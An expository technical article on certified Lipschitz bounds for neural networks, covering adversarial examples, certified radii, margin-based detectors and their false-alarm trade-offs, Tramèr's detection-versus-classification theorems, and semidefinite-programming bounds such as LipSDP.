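# Certified Lipschitz Bounds for Detecting Adversarial Inputs to Neural Network Components

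## Adversarial inputs, Lipschitz constants and detectors

A certified Lipschitz bound is a proven limit on how much a neural network's output can change when its input changes by a given distance. Researchers in machine learning and control engineering want such bounds because a trained network can react strongly to a change too small for a person to notice, and an attacker can search for such a change. A bound limits the harm by capping the network's reaction. Detecting that somebody has altered an input, so that the system can refuse to act on it, is a different task. The two are easy to confuse because both use the same bound.

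A self-driving car might use two neural networks: a traffic-sign classifier, which is a perception component, and a steering controller, which is a control component. The classifier receives a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. It gives each type of sign a score and outputs the type with the highest score. The controller receives a few sensor readings, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and returns a steering angle.

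### Inputs chosen to cause errors

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it choose another class. They found such a change for every image and network they tried. With AlexNet, an image classifier, they turned photographs into near-identical ones that the network labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

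Random changes rarely produce an adversarial input. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made images of handwritten digits barely readable, yet the network still labeled about half of them correctly. Perturbations of about 0.06 designed for the network fooled it every time. Many of the altered images also fooled separately trained networks, so an attacker may not need access to the exact network under attack.

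Szegedy and colleagues called these images adversarial examples. An adversarial example, or adversarial input, is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that the network gives a wrong output. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering the same weakness in both neural networks and support vector machines (an older type of classifier).

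"Small" needs a ruler. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the individual input values. Two norms dominate the literature:

- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … ).
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can give very different sizes for the same change. Shifting all 3,072 values of the sign image by 8/255, a barely visible change in brightness, has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 but an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 has a norm of 1 in both. A guarantee in one norm therefore implies only a weaker guarantee in the other, and a robustness claim is ambiguous unless it states the norm.

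The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation in the stated norm against which the defender claims a guarantee. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the defender choose and announce the budget, and they make no claim about attackers who exceed it. This can exclude one of their motivating cases, a sticker on a stop sign. Suppose the sticker covers 25 pixels of a small image and changes each pixel's three colour values by 0.5. The ℓ2 norm of the change is then √(75 × 0.25), or about 4.3, which is more than eight times the budget of 0.5 that they use in one experiment on images of this size.

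How much perturbation a classifier can tolerate before its answer changes depends partly on its margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. If "stop" scores 9 and "give way" scores 6, with every other sign lower, the margin is 3, and an attacker has to close that gap to change the answer. The margin is a poor measure of safety unless it is combined with a measure of how fast the scores can change. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the margin to 30, but every image keeps its label and the attack is exactly as easy as before. Brau and colleagues point out that an ordinary network can start with a much larger margin than a Lipschitz-bounded one and lose it under a far smaller perturbation.

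The steering controller has no classes, so it has no margin. An engineer must instead decide how many degrees of steering error the car can tolerate, and an input is adversarial if it pushes the error past that limit.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, describe it loosely as a bound on the slope. If the steering controller has a constant of 4 degrees per metre with respect to lane position, an attacker who shifts the position reading by 10 centimetres moves the steering angle by at most 0.4 degrees. How the attacker produced the shift makes no difference.

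*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm as the largest length of the gradient anywhere in the domain, for a differentiable function with a single output whose domain contains the straight line between any two of its points. This holds because the output can't change faster along the line from x to x′ than the steepest slope on that line. For a network with several outputs, L is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives with one row per output. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Networks often have kinks where no derivative exists, and there a generalised gradient replaces the ordinary one.

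For ℓ∞ perturbations the gradient needs a different measure, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. An attacker who may change every pixel a little can push each one in whichever direction helps, and the effects add up. Suppose the gap between the two top scores has a partial derivative of 0.01 with respect to each of the 3,072 values, so that no single value matters much. A shift of 8/255 in all of them can still move the gap by 0.96, almost a third of the margin in the stop-sign example. High-dimensional inputs give an attacker a great many small levers. (A gradient bound, a tool from control engineering, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each partial derivative instead of merging them into one number.)

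A global bound on L covers all inputs, while a local bound covers a stated region, typically a ball around one input, and is often much smaller. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, explain why global bounds suit classifiers poorly. An ideal classifier would hold its scores nearly constant over wide regions and change them sharply at the borders between classes. The steep borders determine the global constant, although most inputs lie in the flat regions. In their experiments, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than those from the global method.

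They also turned the local bound into what they describe as the first formal guarantee for individual inputs. For each other class, they divided the gap between its score and the predicted class's score by the steepest slope that gap can have inside a ball around the input. The smallest of these ratios, capped at the ball's radius, is a distance within which no perturbation can change the predicted class.

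Some networks have no global Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues review the result that dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformer networks, is not globally Lipschitz, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. A Lipschitz bound for such a component can hold only over a limited region.

### Certified bounds and sampled estimates

Engineers usually can't compute L exactly, because they can't test every pair of inputs, so they use a bound or an estimate instead. A certified Lipschitz bound is a number proven to be at least L, so any error is an overestimate. A local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio of output change to input change measured over selected pairs of inputs, which are found by sampling or by searching for places where the output changes quickly. By definition, L is at least as large as every such ratio, so the estimate can't exceed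 L but may fall below it.

Underestimating the constant can hide a possible attack, while overestimating it causes false alarms. Suppose the gap between "stop" and "give way" has a true constant of 20, the margin is 3 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.2. The gap can shrink by up to 20 × 0.2 = 4, so an attack may succeed. An engineer who sampled a few thousand pairs and found no ratio above 5 would compute a worst case of 1 and declare the image safe. With a certified bound of 200, the engineer would rightly flag this image, but would also flag many that no attacker within the budget could make the network misclassify.

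Estimated Lipschitz constants can be far too low in practice. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), the empirically computed constant for a convolutional network was about three orders of magnitude below the largest local constant. The researchers confirmed that the network actually reached ratios that large, but only in a small neighbourhood around each sample, which widely spaced pairs tend to miss. Zhang and colleagues, whose detectors use local estimates, acknowledge that an estimate can fall below the value their proof needs, which voids the guarantee for that input without warning.

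### The product of the layers' norms

The simplest certified bound goes back to Szegedy and colleagues. A feedforward network passes its input through a chain of layers, and a perturbation that grows by at most L₁ in one layer and at most L₂ in the next grows by at most L₁ × L₂ over both. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding a constant changes no distances and ReLU never increases one. The weight matrix is all that counts, and for a network of K such layers

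L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖.

Each factor is the spectral norm of the matrix in ℓ2, and the largest sum of absolute values along a row in ℓ∞. Standard software computes either quickly for an ordinary matrix, and the resulting bound is global.

The product of the layers' bounds can also be very large. For AlexNet's eight layers, Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 790,000, even without the factors that normalisation steps between layers may add. A bound of that size would allow a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 0.01 to move the scores by almost 8,000. Cissé and colleagues note in *Parseval Networks* (2017) that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth.

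The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the product of the layer norms. Multiplying the norms assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which need not be true of real layers. Huster and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The slope of |x| is never steeper than 1, so L = 1. In ℓ∞, the layer that produces x and −x has norm 1 and the layer that adds the two results has norm 2, so the product is 2. The product is too large because it allows for both terms growing at once, although one of them is always zero. They also prove that no network of linear and ReLU layers can represent |x| with a product below 2. Tighter methods use more information about the activation functions, for instance by describing them with quadratic constraints.

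Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large product of layer bounds does not show that adversarial inputs exist, but a small enough product rules them out. They suggested penalising the layer bounds during training, an early form of the idea behind networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant.

### Detectors and fallbacks

A detector examines each input and decides whether the system should use the network's output or switch to a fallback. Zhang and colleagues give a safe stop as the fallback for a self-driving car and human review for a service that moderates uploaded images. The steering controller might switch to a simpler control law with well-understood behaviour. The detector does not need to work out the correct output for an input it rejects. A Lipschitz-based detector typically rejects an input whose margin is too small given the declared perturbation budget and the available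 Lipschitz bound.

Two rates describe a detector's performance. The true positive rate is the share of successful adversarial inputs that it rejects. This excludes perturbed images that the classifier still labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it rejects. If a detector for the sign classifier rejects 190 of 200 successful adversarial images and 80 of 1,000 clean ones, its true positive rate is 95% and its false positive rate is 8%. At that false positive rate, if a camera delivers 30 clean frames a second, the detector will needlessly reject more than two of them every second on average.

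Neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate is very informative on its own. A detector that rejects every input catches every attack, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it would satisfy a definition of certified detection that required only this. But it also rejects every clean image, so the car never reads a sign. A detector that rejects half of all inputs at random has a rate of 50% on both measures. To be useful, a detector needs a true positive rate higher than its false positive rate, and for a car the gap must be wide.

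*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) includes this requirement in its definition of robustness. A classifier with a reject option counts as robust on an input only if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every perturbed version within the budget. Rejecting a clean input is an error, so a detector that rejects everything does not count as robust.

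A small margin is ambiguous evidence of an attack. An adversary may have altered an image of a stop sign just enough to change its predicted class, or the sign may have been dirty and photographed at dusk. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list "the paradox of detection without distinction" among the gaps between certified robustness and security in deployed systems. A large margin can show that a prediction is stable, but Brau and colleagues stress that a stable prediction may still be wrong. If a classifier misreads a clean sign with a large margin, it will give the same wrong label throughout the certified neighbourhood.

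Claims in this field rest on different kinds of evidence. A proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, including attacks not yet invented, but it may require a constant that nobody can compute. Computation gives a valid constant for one network. Benchmark experiments measure accuracy, rejections and false alarms on a fixed set of images, and an empirical true positive rate reflects only the attacks the experimenters ran. An attack study can refute a claim that a detector works, but a failed attack does not prove the claim. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found that many missed adversarial inputs even when the attacker knew nothing of the defence. Control-loop studies track how an error affects a moving car, where a wrong steering angle changes the next sensor reading. Software checks test whether a guarantee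 derived for exact real numbers still holds after the rounding in the program that runs.

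## Proofs: which inputs a Lipschitz bound can reject

A few short proofs show which attacks a detector always catches if it uses the margin and a certified Lipschitz bound, and why it also rejects some clean inputs.

### The certified radius

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that if L bounds the Lipschitz constant of a classifier in the ℓ2 norm, then no perturbation shorter than

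r = margin / (√2 · L)

can change the predicted class. This distance is the certified radius. The scores in question are the raw ones, before the softmax step that many classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so leaving it out changes no label.

The √2 is there because two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose the network labels an input z "stop", and a perturbation δ changes the "stop" score by a and the "give way" score by b. The gap between them changes by a − b, and three steps limit that change:

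1. |a − b| ≤ |a| + |b|. The two sides are equal when one score falls and the other rises.
2. |a| + |b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²). This holds because 2(a² + b²) − (|a| + |b|)² equals (|a| − |b|)², which is never negative.
3. √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖₂. The numbers a and b are two entries in the list of all score changes, and the whole list has length at most L‖δ‖₂.

The gap can therefore shrink by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. If the margin is larger than that, "stop" still scores higher than "give way" and every other class, since the others all start at least as far behind. The worst case for the defender is a perturbation that lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount, without changing any other score.

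Tsuzuku and colleagues measure the margin in favour of the true class, which is unavailable to a deployed detector. The same three steps work for whichever class the network predicts, so the detector can use the margin in favour of that class instead.

An engineer who knows more about the network than just L can often certify a larger radius. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) starts from a cruder calculation, which gives each score its own constant and assumes that the predicted class's score falls as far as it can while its rival's rises as far as it can. If the engineer knows only that each constant is at most L, this calculation lets the gap shrink by 2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, which is too pessimistic because the two scores can't both change by the full L · ‖δ‖₂ at once. The paper then improves on this by directly bounding how fast the gap between each pair of scores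 can change. That bound doesn't need the factor of √2, so neither did the stop-sign example, which used a gap constant of 20.

Tsuzuku and colleagues get a similar improvement from the weights of the last layer. Suppose the earlier layers compute a list of features with Lipschitz constant at most L′, and the last layer scores each class by multiplying the features by that class's row of weights. The gap between two classes' scores then depends only on the difference between their rows, w₁ − w₂, and can change by at most L′ · ‖w₁ − w₂‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂. This bound is never worse than the √2 formula with L computed as L′ times the spectral norm of the last layer, and it is much better for classes with similar weights. If the only two rows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their difference has length 0.63, while √2 times the spectral norm is 1.90, so the certified radius triples.

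Zhang and colleagues give the factor as 2^((p−1)/p) for the ℓp norm, with L measured in the same norm. This is √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞.

### Rejecting inputs with a small radius

The detector's rule is to reject an input if its certified radius is below ε. In terms of scores, it rejects if the margin is below √2 · L · ε. (A radius of exactly ε leaves room for a tie between two classes, so a careful implementation rejects that case too.)

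Researchers usually compute the radius around a clean test image to show that no attack within that radius can change the image's label. A detector receives only the input z, which an attacker may already have altered, so it computes the radius around z instead.

The detector rejects every input within the attack budget ε whose predicted class differs from that of the clean original. Suppose an attacker makes z by moving a clean input x by at most ε, and the detector accepts z. Then z has a certified radius larger than ε, so every input within ε of z has the same predicted class as z. Distance is symmetric, so x is one of those inputs and has the same predicted class as z.

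Zhang and colleagues call a detector with this property a certified detector. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker found the perturbation, so it holds equally against an attacker who knows the network, the bound and the rejection rule.

An accepted input may still have the wrong label, because the proof shows only that the network would have given the clean input the same label. An attacker who finds a sign that the network misclassifies with a large margin needs no perturbation. The proof also does not depend on what the images show, so if genuine images of a stop sign and a give-way sign were both within ε of an accepted input, the network would give them the same label and misclassify at least one of them.

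### Why a valid bound cannot serve as an alarm

An alarm based directly on a certified global Lipschitz bound L would never go off. A monitor could store a trusted image and its scores, then raise an alarm if the next image's scores differed from them by more than L times the change in the image. But the bound rules this out for every pair of inputs, including pairs in which one input is adversarial.

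For example, a toy classifier might take a single number t as input and score "stop" as t/√2 and "give way" as −t/√2. When t changes, the pair of scores moves by the same distance in the ℓ2 norm, so L = 1. The label changes at t = 0. A clean input at t = 0.283 has the label "stop" and a margin of 0.4. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move it to t = −0.217, where the label is "give way" and the margin is 0.307. The attack succeeds, yet the scores move by 0.5, which is the most the bound allows.

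If the alarm did go off, it would point to an error in the bound or a fault in the computer. With a local bound, one of the two inputs could also lie outside the region where the bound holds. Real inputs can exceed a local Lipschitz estimate, unlike a valid bound. But a clean input in a steep part of the network can exceed the estimate as easily as an adversarial one, so the alarm would be little evidence of who or what caused the change.

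A small margin is the useful signal for detecting adversarial inputs, because an attacker must use part of the budget to reach the boundary between two classes and has only the rest to build a margin on the other side. Successful adversarial inputs within the budget therefore lie close to a boundary.

Leino and colleagues point out that a rule of this kind rejects every input within ε of a boundary, including clean ones. No tighter bound can prevent this, because if an input with a different label lies within ε of z, a certified radius above ε for z would be false. Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason their own detectors have high false positive rates, and note that a larger budget makes the problem worse because the detector has to reject inputs farther from the boundary.

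A loose bound causes further false alarms on inputs that are nowhere near a boundary. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose it can be on a small network trained in the ordinary way. The median certified radius was 0.012. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works, needed a median of 0.97, which is about 80 times as far. They split this gap into three factors:

- The computed bound was about 40 times the network's global Lipschitz constant.
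- The global constant was about 1.1 times the local one.
- The radius that the local constant would give was still about 1.8 times too short to reach the attacks that DeepFool found.

The split is approximate because the two true constants could only be estimated from the steepest gradients found. But nearly all of the looseness came from the difficulty of computing L, and very little from using one constant for all inputs. With a budget of 0.5, a detector based on that bound would reject at least half of the clean inputs, and probably almost all of them. DeepFool needed a perturbation larger than 0.5 for at least half of the clean inputs.

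### The two-margin inequality

Zhang and colleagues state exactly how small the margin of an adversarial input must be. Write q(x) for the margin of a clean input x and q(x̂) for the margin of an adversarial version x̂, each measured in favour of its own predicted class. If the two have different labels and lie within ε of each other, then

q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε.

To prove this, suppose the network labels x "stop" and x̂ "give way", and let G be the "give way" score minus the "stop" score.

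- At x, "stop" leads every other class by at least q(x), so G is at most −q(x).
- At x̂, "give way" leads every other class by at least q(x̂), so G is at least q(x̂).
- Between x and x̂, G has therefore risen by at least q(x) + q(x̂).
- The three steps behind the certified radius show that a gap between two scores can't change by more than √2 · L · ε over that distance.

When an attack succeeds, the clean margin q(x) and the adversarial margin q(x̂) add up to at most √2 · L · ε. If q(x) alone is greater than √2 · L · ε, then q(x̂) would have to be negative. This is impossible, because no input has a negative margin in favour of its own predicted class, so no attack of size ε or less can succeed on that clean input. This is the certified radius again, stated in terms of the clean input's margin.

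If the detector knew the clean margin, it could subtract it and use a lower threshold. It doesn't, because it never sees the clean input, and for an input that nobody has altered there is no separate clean original to compare with. Zhang and colleagues handle this by using the one thing that is certain about the clean margin, which is that it is not negative. Setting q(x) to zero gives the test "reject if the margin is below √2 · L · ε", and dividing both sides by √2 · L turns it into the radius rule. (In their experiments this test raised fewer false alarms than a rule based on the certified radius of the same network. The algebra can't account for that, so the two tests must have used different constants or margins.)

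Take L = 1 and ε = 0.5, so that the threshold is √2 × 1 × 0.5, or about 0.707.

A clean input with a margin of 1.2 has a certified radius of 0.849. The detector accepts it, and no attack within the budget can change its label.

A clean input with a margin of 0.5 has a certified radius of only 0.354, so the detector raises a false alarm and rejects it.

A clean input with a margin of 0.4 is vulnerable to attack, but the adversarial version has a margin of at most 0.707 − 0.4 = 0.307. That is below the threshold, so the detector rejects it. The toy classifier reaches this limit exactly, so no smaller limit can be proved from L alone.

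### Halving the threshold

The false alarm at a margin of 0.5 looks avoidable. An attack on that input can reach a margin of at most 0.207, so a detector with a threshold well below 0.707 would still catch the attack.

The two-margin inequality lets us lower the threshold to 0.354, because two numbers that add up to at most 0.707 can't both be greater than 0.354. If a clean input has a margin above 0.354, every successful adversarial version of it has a margin below 0.354, so a detector with this threshold accepts the clean input and rejects the attack. It also accepts many more clean inputs than a detector with the full threshold.

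Clean inputs that the halved threshold rejects are less well protected. If a clean input has a margin of 0.1, the attacker can reach the boundary with little of the budget and use the rest to give the wrong label a margin of up to 0.607. The full threshold of 0.707 rejects the resulting input, but the halved one can accept it. In the toy classifier, the attacker does this by moving t from 0.071 to −0.429.

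| Clean margin | Largest margin an attack can reach | Threshold 0.707 | Threshold 0.354 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | No attack succeeds | Accepts the clean input | Accepts the clean input |
| 0.5 | 0.207 | Rejects the clean input and the attack | Accepts the clean input, rejects the attack |
| 0.4 | 0.307 | Rejects the clean input and the attack | Accepts the clean input, rejects the attack |
| 0.1 | 0.607 | Rejects the clean input and the attack | Rejects the clean input, may accept the attack |

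How much this matters depends on what the attacker can choose. If the attacker has to work with whatever the camera sees, the halved threshold fails only on images that the detector would have rejected without the attack. These failures still do harm, because the car acts on a wrong label instead of handing over to its fallback. An attacker who can choose when to attack can seek out these images, for example by waiting for a dirty sign at dusk.

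The halved threshold meets the standard Tramèr uses, which already counts a rejected clean input as a failure, so an attack on that input can't add another. It does not give a certified detector as Zhang and colleagues define it, because their definition covers attacks on every clean input, including those the detector rejects. The choice of threshold therefore depends on which definition is used.

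Leino and colleagues prove that the halved rule has a property they call global robustness, which applies to all accepted inputs, clean or not. If a detector accepts only inputs with a certified radius above ε/2, then any two accepted inputs within ε of each other have the same label. This is because the midpoint between them lies within ε/2 of both, so it must share its label with each. The detector therefore puts a strip of rejected inputs, at least ε wide, between any two classes. With the full threshold of ε, the strip is at least 2ε wide and contains more clean inputs.

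### Detection at ε and classification at ε/2

The factor of two also applies beyond Lipschitz bounds. Tramèr proved that any detector robust at distance ε can be converted into a classifier robust at distance ε/2, and vice versa, though the conversions may need far too much computation to be practical.

In these theorems, a classifier cannot reject inputs. It is robust on an input at a given distance if it correctly labels that input and every other input within that distance. A detector is robust if it correctly labels the clean input and either rejects or correctly labels each perturbed version within that distance.

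**From a detector to a classifier.** Start with a detector and build a classifier that handles an input z as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, output its label.
2. If it rejects z, search for an accepted input within ε/2 of z, and output the label of that one.
3. If there is no such input, output a label at random.

Suppose the detector is robust at ε on a clean input x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to z. If the detector accepts z, its label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search must succeed, because x is itself an accepted input within ε/2 of z. The search may find a different accepted input, but that input is also within ε/2 of z, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x and the detector labels it correctly. The new classifier is therefore correct at ε/2 on every clean input where the detector is robust at ε, so its share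 of failures at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's share at ε.

**From a classifier to a detector.** A classifier can be turned into a detector that labels z and then searches for an input within ε/2 of z that the classifier labels differently. If one exists, the detector rejects z. Otherwise it outputs the label.

If the classifier is robust at ε/2 on a clean input x, every point within ε/2 of x has the correct label, so the search finds nothing and the detector accepts x. If an attacker then moves x by at most ε to z and the detector accepts z, every point within ε/2 of z has the same label as z. The point halfway between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so it has both the correct label and the label of z, which means z's label is correct.

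Tramèr states both theorems for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The proof of the second also requires that a halfway point exist, as it always does under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

Tramèr notes that the idea is familiar from error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning 000 into 111 takes three flips. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by taking the majority. A code can thus detect about twice as many errors as it can correct. In this analogy, the clean image corresponds to the transmitted message and the attacker's perturbation to the noise.

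Both constructions involve searching every input within ε/2 of z, which is generally intractable for a neural network. The network's labels form irregular regions in thousands of dimensions, so a search that finds nothing may have missed something.

A certified radius replaces the search in the second construction. If the radius around z is greater than ε/2, no input within ε/2 can have a different label, so the detector can accept z after a single run of the network. This is the halved-threshold rule. Tramèr describes certified classifiers in general as an efficient but approximate version of the construction. They are approximate because certification can fail on a robust input, which the detector then rejects needlessly. The construction of a classifier from a detector has no such shortcut, because a Lipschitz bound can prove that the label doesn't change within a region but doesn't help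 to find an accepted input nearby.

The two constructions also affect clean accuracy differently. A classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on clean inputs as the detector, but a detector built from a classifier is correct on a clean input only if the classifier was robust there, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. The other clean inputs either trigger false alarms or are ones the classifier had already mislabelled.

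### What a detector with few false alarms requires

Suppose a detector designed for perturbations up to 0.5 rejects 5% of clean images by mistake, some attack gets past it on 2% of images, and the underlying classifier mislabels 3% of clean images. Tramèr adds the three figures to get an upper limit on the share of images on which the detector is not robust, here 10%. The theorems then imply that some classifier correctly labels at least 90% of images under every perturbation up to 0.25. If the best known classifiers fall far short of 90% at that distance, either the detector amounts to a breakthrough in classification or its figures are wrong. Tramèr used this test to check claims about published detectors.

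The false positive rate of a Lipschitz-based detector follows directly from the certified radii of clean inputs. With the halved threshold, it is the share of clean inputs whose certified radius falls short of ε/2. If the network has a certified radius above 0.25 on only 70% of clean inputs, a detector for a budget of 0.5 rejects the other 30%. With the full threshold, the radius has to exceed 0.5, so the false positive rate is at least as high. The detector therefore cannot make up for a fragile classifier. It raises few false alarms only if the classifier already keeps its label within ε/2 of most clean inputs and the bound is tight enough to prove it.

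One possible objection is that the theorem's classifier might take longer to run than the age of the universe, and robust classification might be easy with that much computing time. Tramèr admits that nobody knows whether this is so, but gives reasons to doubt it. The construction uses the trained detector as it is and needs no further training data, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, training against attacks can produce a network that resists every attack tried on its training images, but it is difficult to extend that resistance to new images. Mathematical limits on classifiers also carry over to detectors, provided that the limits don't depend on computing time. If every classifier with a given clean accuracy must fail on some share of inputs at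 ε/2, then every detector with that accuracy must fail on at least the same share at ε.

This argument is weaker for certified methods, as Tramèr also says. With unlimited time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point near an input, so computing power clearly helps there. The published figures still fit the factor of two closely. A certified classifier by a different Zhang and colleagues (2020) was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. A certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) reached 37% at 8/255. When the distances were doubled to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%. Each pair compares only two systems, so the agreement may be partly due to chance, but these figures give no sign that a reject option more than doubles the distance that can be certified.

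The theorems do not cover stickers and other patches, at least when the size of an attack is measured by the number of neighbouring pixels it changes. This measure violates the triangle inequality, because a small patch in the top left corner of an image and another in the bottom right add up to a change that no small patch could make. The argument that two steps of size ε/2 add up to a step of size at most ε therefore fails.

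These proofs don't rule out a detector that raises no false alarms, but such a detector requires clean inputs of different classes to be far enough apart. If the detector with the full threshold accepts two clean inputs with different labels, they must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would need two labels. With the halved threshold, a distance of more than ε is enough.

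Leino and colleagues show that for any finite set of inputs this separation is also sufficient. Suppose there are two classes, every "stop" image is more than 2ε from every "give way" image, and a classifier gives each point in the space of images the class of the nearest image in the set. Every image in the set is then more than ε from the class boundary. The classifier's score is the distance to the boundary divided by ε, positive on the "stop" side and negative on the "give way" side. The distance can't change by more than the point moves, so the score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε. Every image in the set has a score of more than 1 in size, which is more than ε times that constant, so the detector accepts them all. This constant is global, so in principle a detector can use a global bound and still accept every image in the set, even though Hein and Andriushchenko found that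 local bounds certified more on the networks they tested.

The construction only shows that such a classifier exists. The classifier has to store every image in the set, and there is no guarantee that it would label new ones well. Leino and colleagues caution that training may not find a network like it, and that even if it does, the engineer still has to prove that the network's Lipschitz constant is small. The score in the construction has a sharp ridge wherever two stretches of boundary are equally far away. This ridge is much like the kink in |x|, for which the product of the layers' norms is at least double the true constant. A detector that relied on that product would use at most half the network's true certified radius.

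## Computed bounds: quadratic constraints and semidefinite programming

When a trained network's weights are fixed, the product of the layers' norms gives a certified bound quickly, but it uses only the fact that the activation function never increases a distance. ReLU's output also never moves in the opposite direction to its input. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, used both properties in a method called LipSDP. It replaces each activation with an inequality, combines the inequalities with the weights, and searches for the smallest bound that follows from them.

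### Slope limits as quadratic constraints

Consider one neuron and two different inputs to the network. Between the two inputs, the number that enters the neuron's activation function changes by Δv, and the number that leaves it changes by Δz. The activation is slope-restricted on [α, β] if

α ≤ Δz / Δv ≤ β

for every such pair. In other words, a straight line through any two points on the activation's graph has a slope between α and β. For ReLU the slope is 0 if both points lie to the left of zero, 1 if both lie to the right, and something in between if they lie on opposite sides, so α = 0 and β = 1. The same limits hold for tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation. They also hold for the sigmoid, although Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, point out that its slope never exceeds 1/4.

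A ratio s lies between α and β exactly when (s − α)(β − s) is not negative. Setting s = Δz/Δv and multiplying by Δv² gives

(Δz − αΔv)(βΔv − Δz) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of a component satisfies. Because it concerns changes between two inputs, researchers call it an incremental quadratic constraint. With the limits 0 and 1 it becomes

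Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0,

so the output moves in the same direction as the input, or stays still, and never moves further.

Many functions other than ReLU satisfy this inequality. In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) explain that replacing ReLU with the constraints is safe because any property that holds for everything the constraints allow also holds for the real network. The resulting bound can be loose, because it also has to cover behaviour that the real network may never show.

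### One inequality for the whole network

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, whose activation φ has slopes between 0 and 1. Give each hidden neuron i a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, and let T be the diagonal matrix of these multipliers. LipSDP looks for multipliers and a number ρ that satisfy

M = [ −ρI , W₁ᵀT ; TW₁ , W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ] ⪯ 0.

The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, and ⪯ 0 means that uᵀMu ≤ 0 for every vector u, or equivalently that M has no positive eigenvalue. If the inequality holds, √ρ is a certified Lipschitz bound in the ℓ2 norm. The proof takes three steps:

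1. Choose any two inputs and call their difference Δx. The numbers entering the activations change by Δv = W₁Δx, because b₁ cancels. The numbers leaving them change by some Δz, and the network's output changes by Δf = W₂Δz.
2. Let u be the list Δx followed by the list Δz. Multiplying out uᵀMu ≤ 0 gives −ρ‖Δx‖² + ‖Δf‖² + 2 Σ λᵢΔzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ 0.
3. Each term of the sum is a multiplier times a neuron's quadratic constraint, so none is negative. Leaving the sum out therefore keeps the inequality true, and what remains is ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖².

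For a deeper network, u also contains the changes in every later hidden layer, and the inequality has a similar sum for each of those layers. M then has one row for each input value and one for each hidden neuron.

The entries of M depend linearly on ρ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program. Such programs are convex, so any local optimum is also global. The resulting Lipschitz bound, √ρ, is never larger than the product of the layers' norms. With one hidden layer, for instance, setting every multiplier to ‖W₂‖² satisfies the inequality with ρ = ‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖², the square of that product, so the smallest ρ can be no larger.

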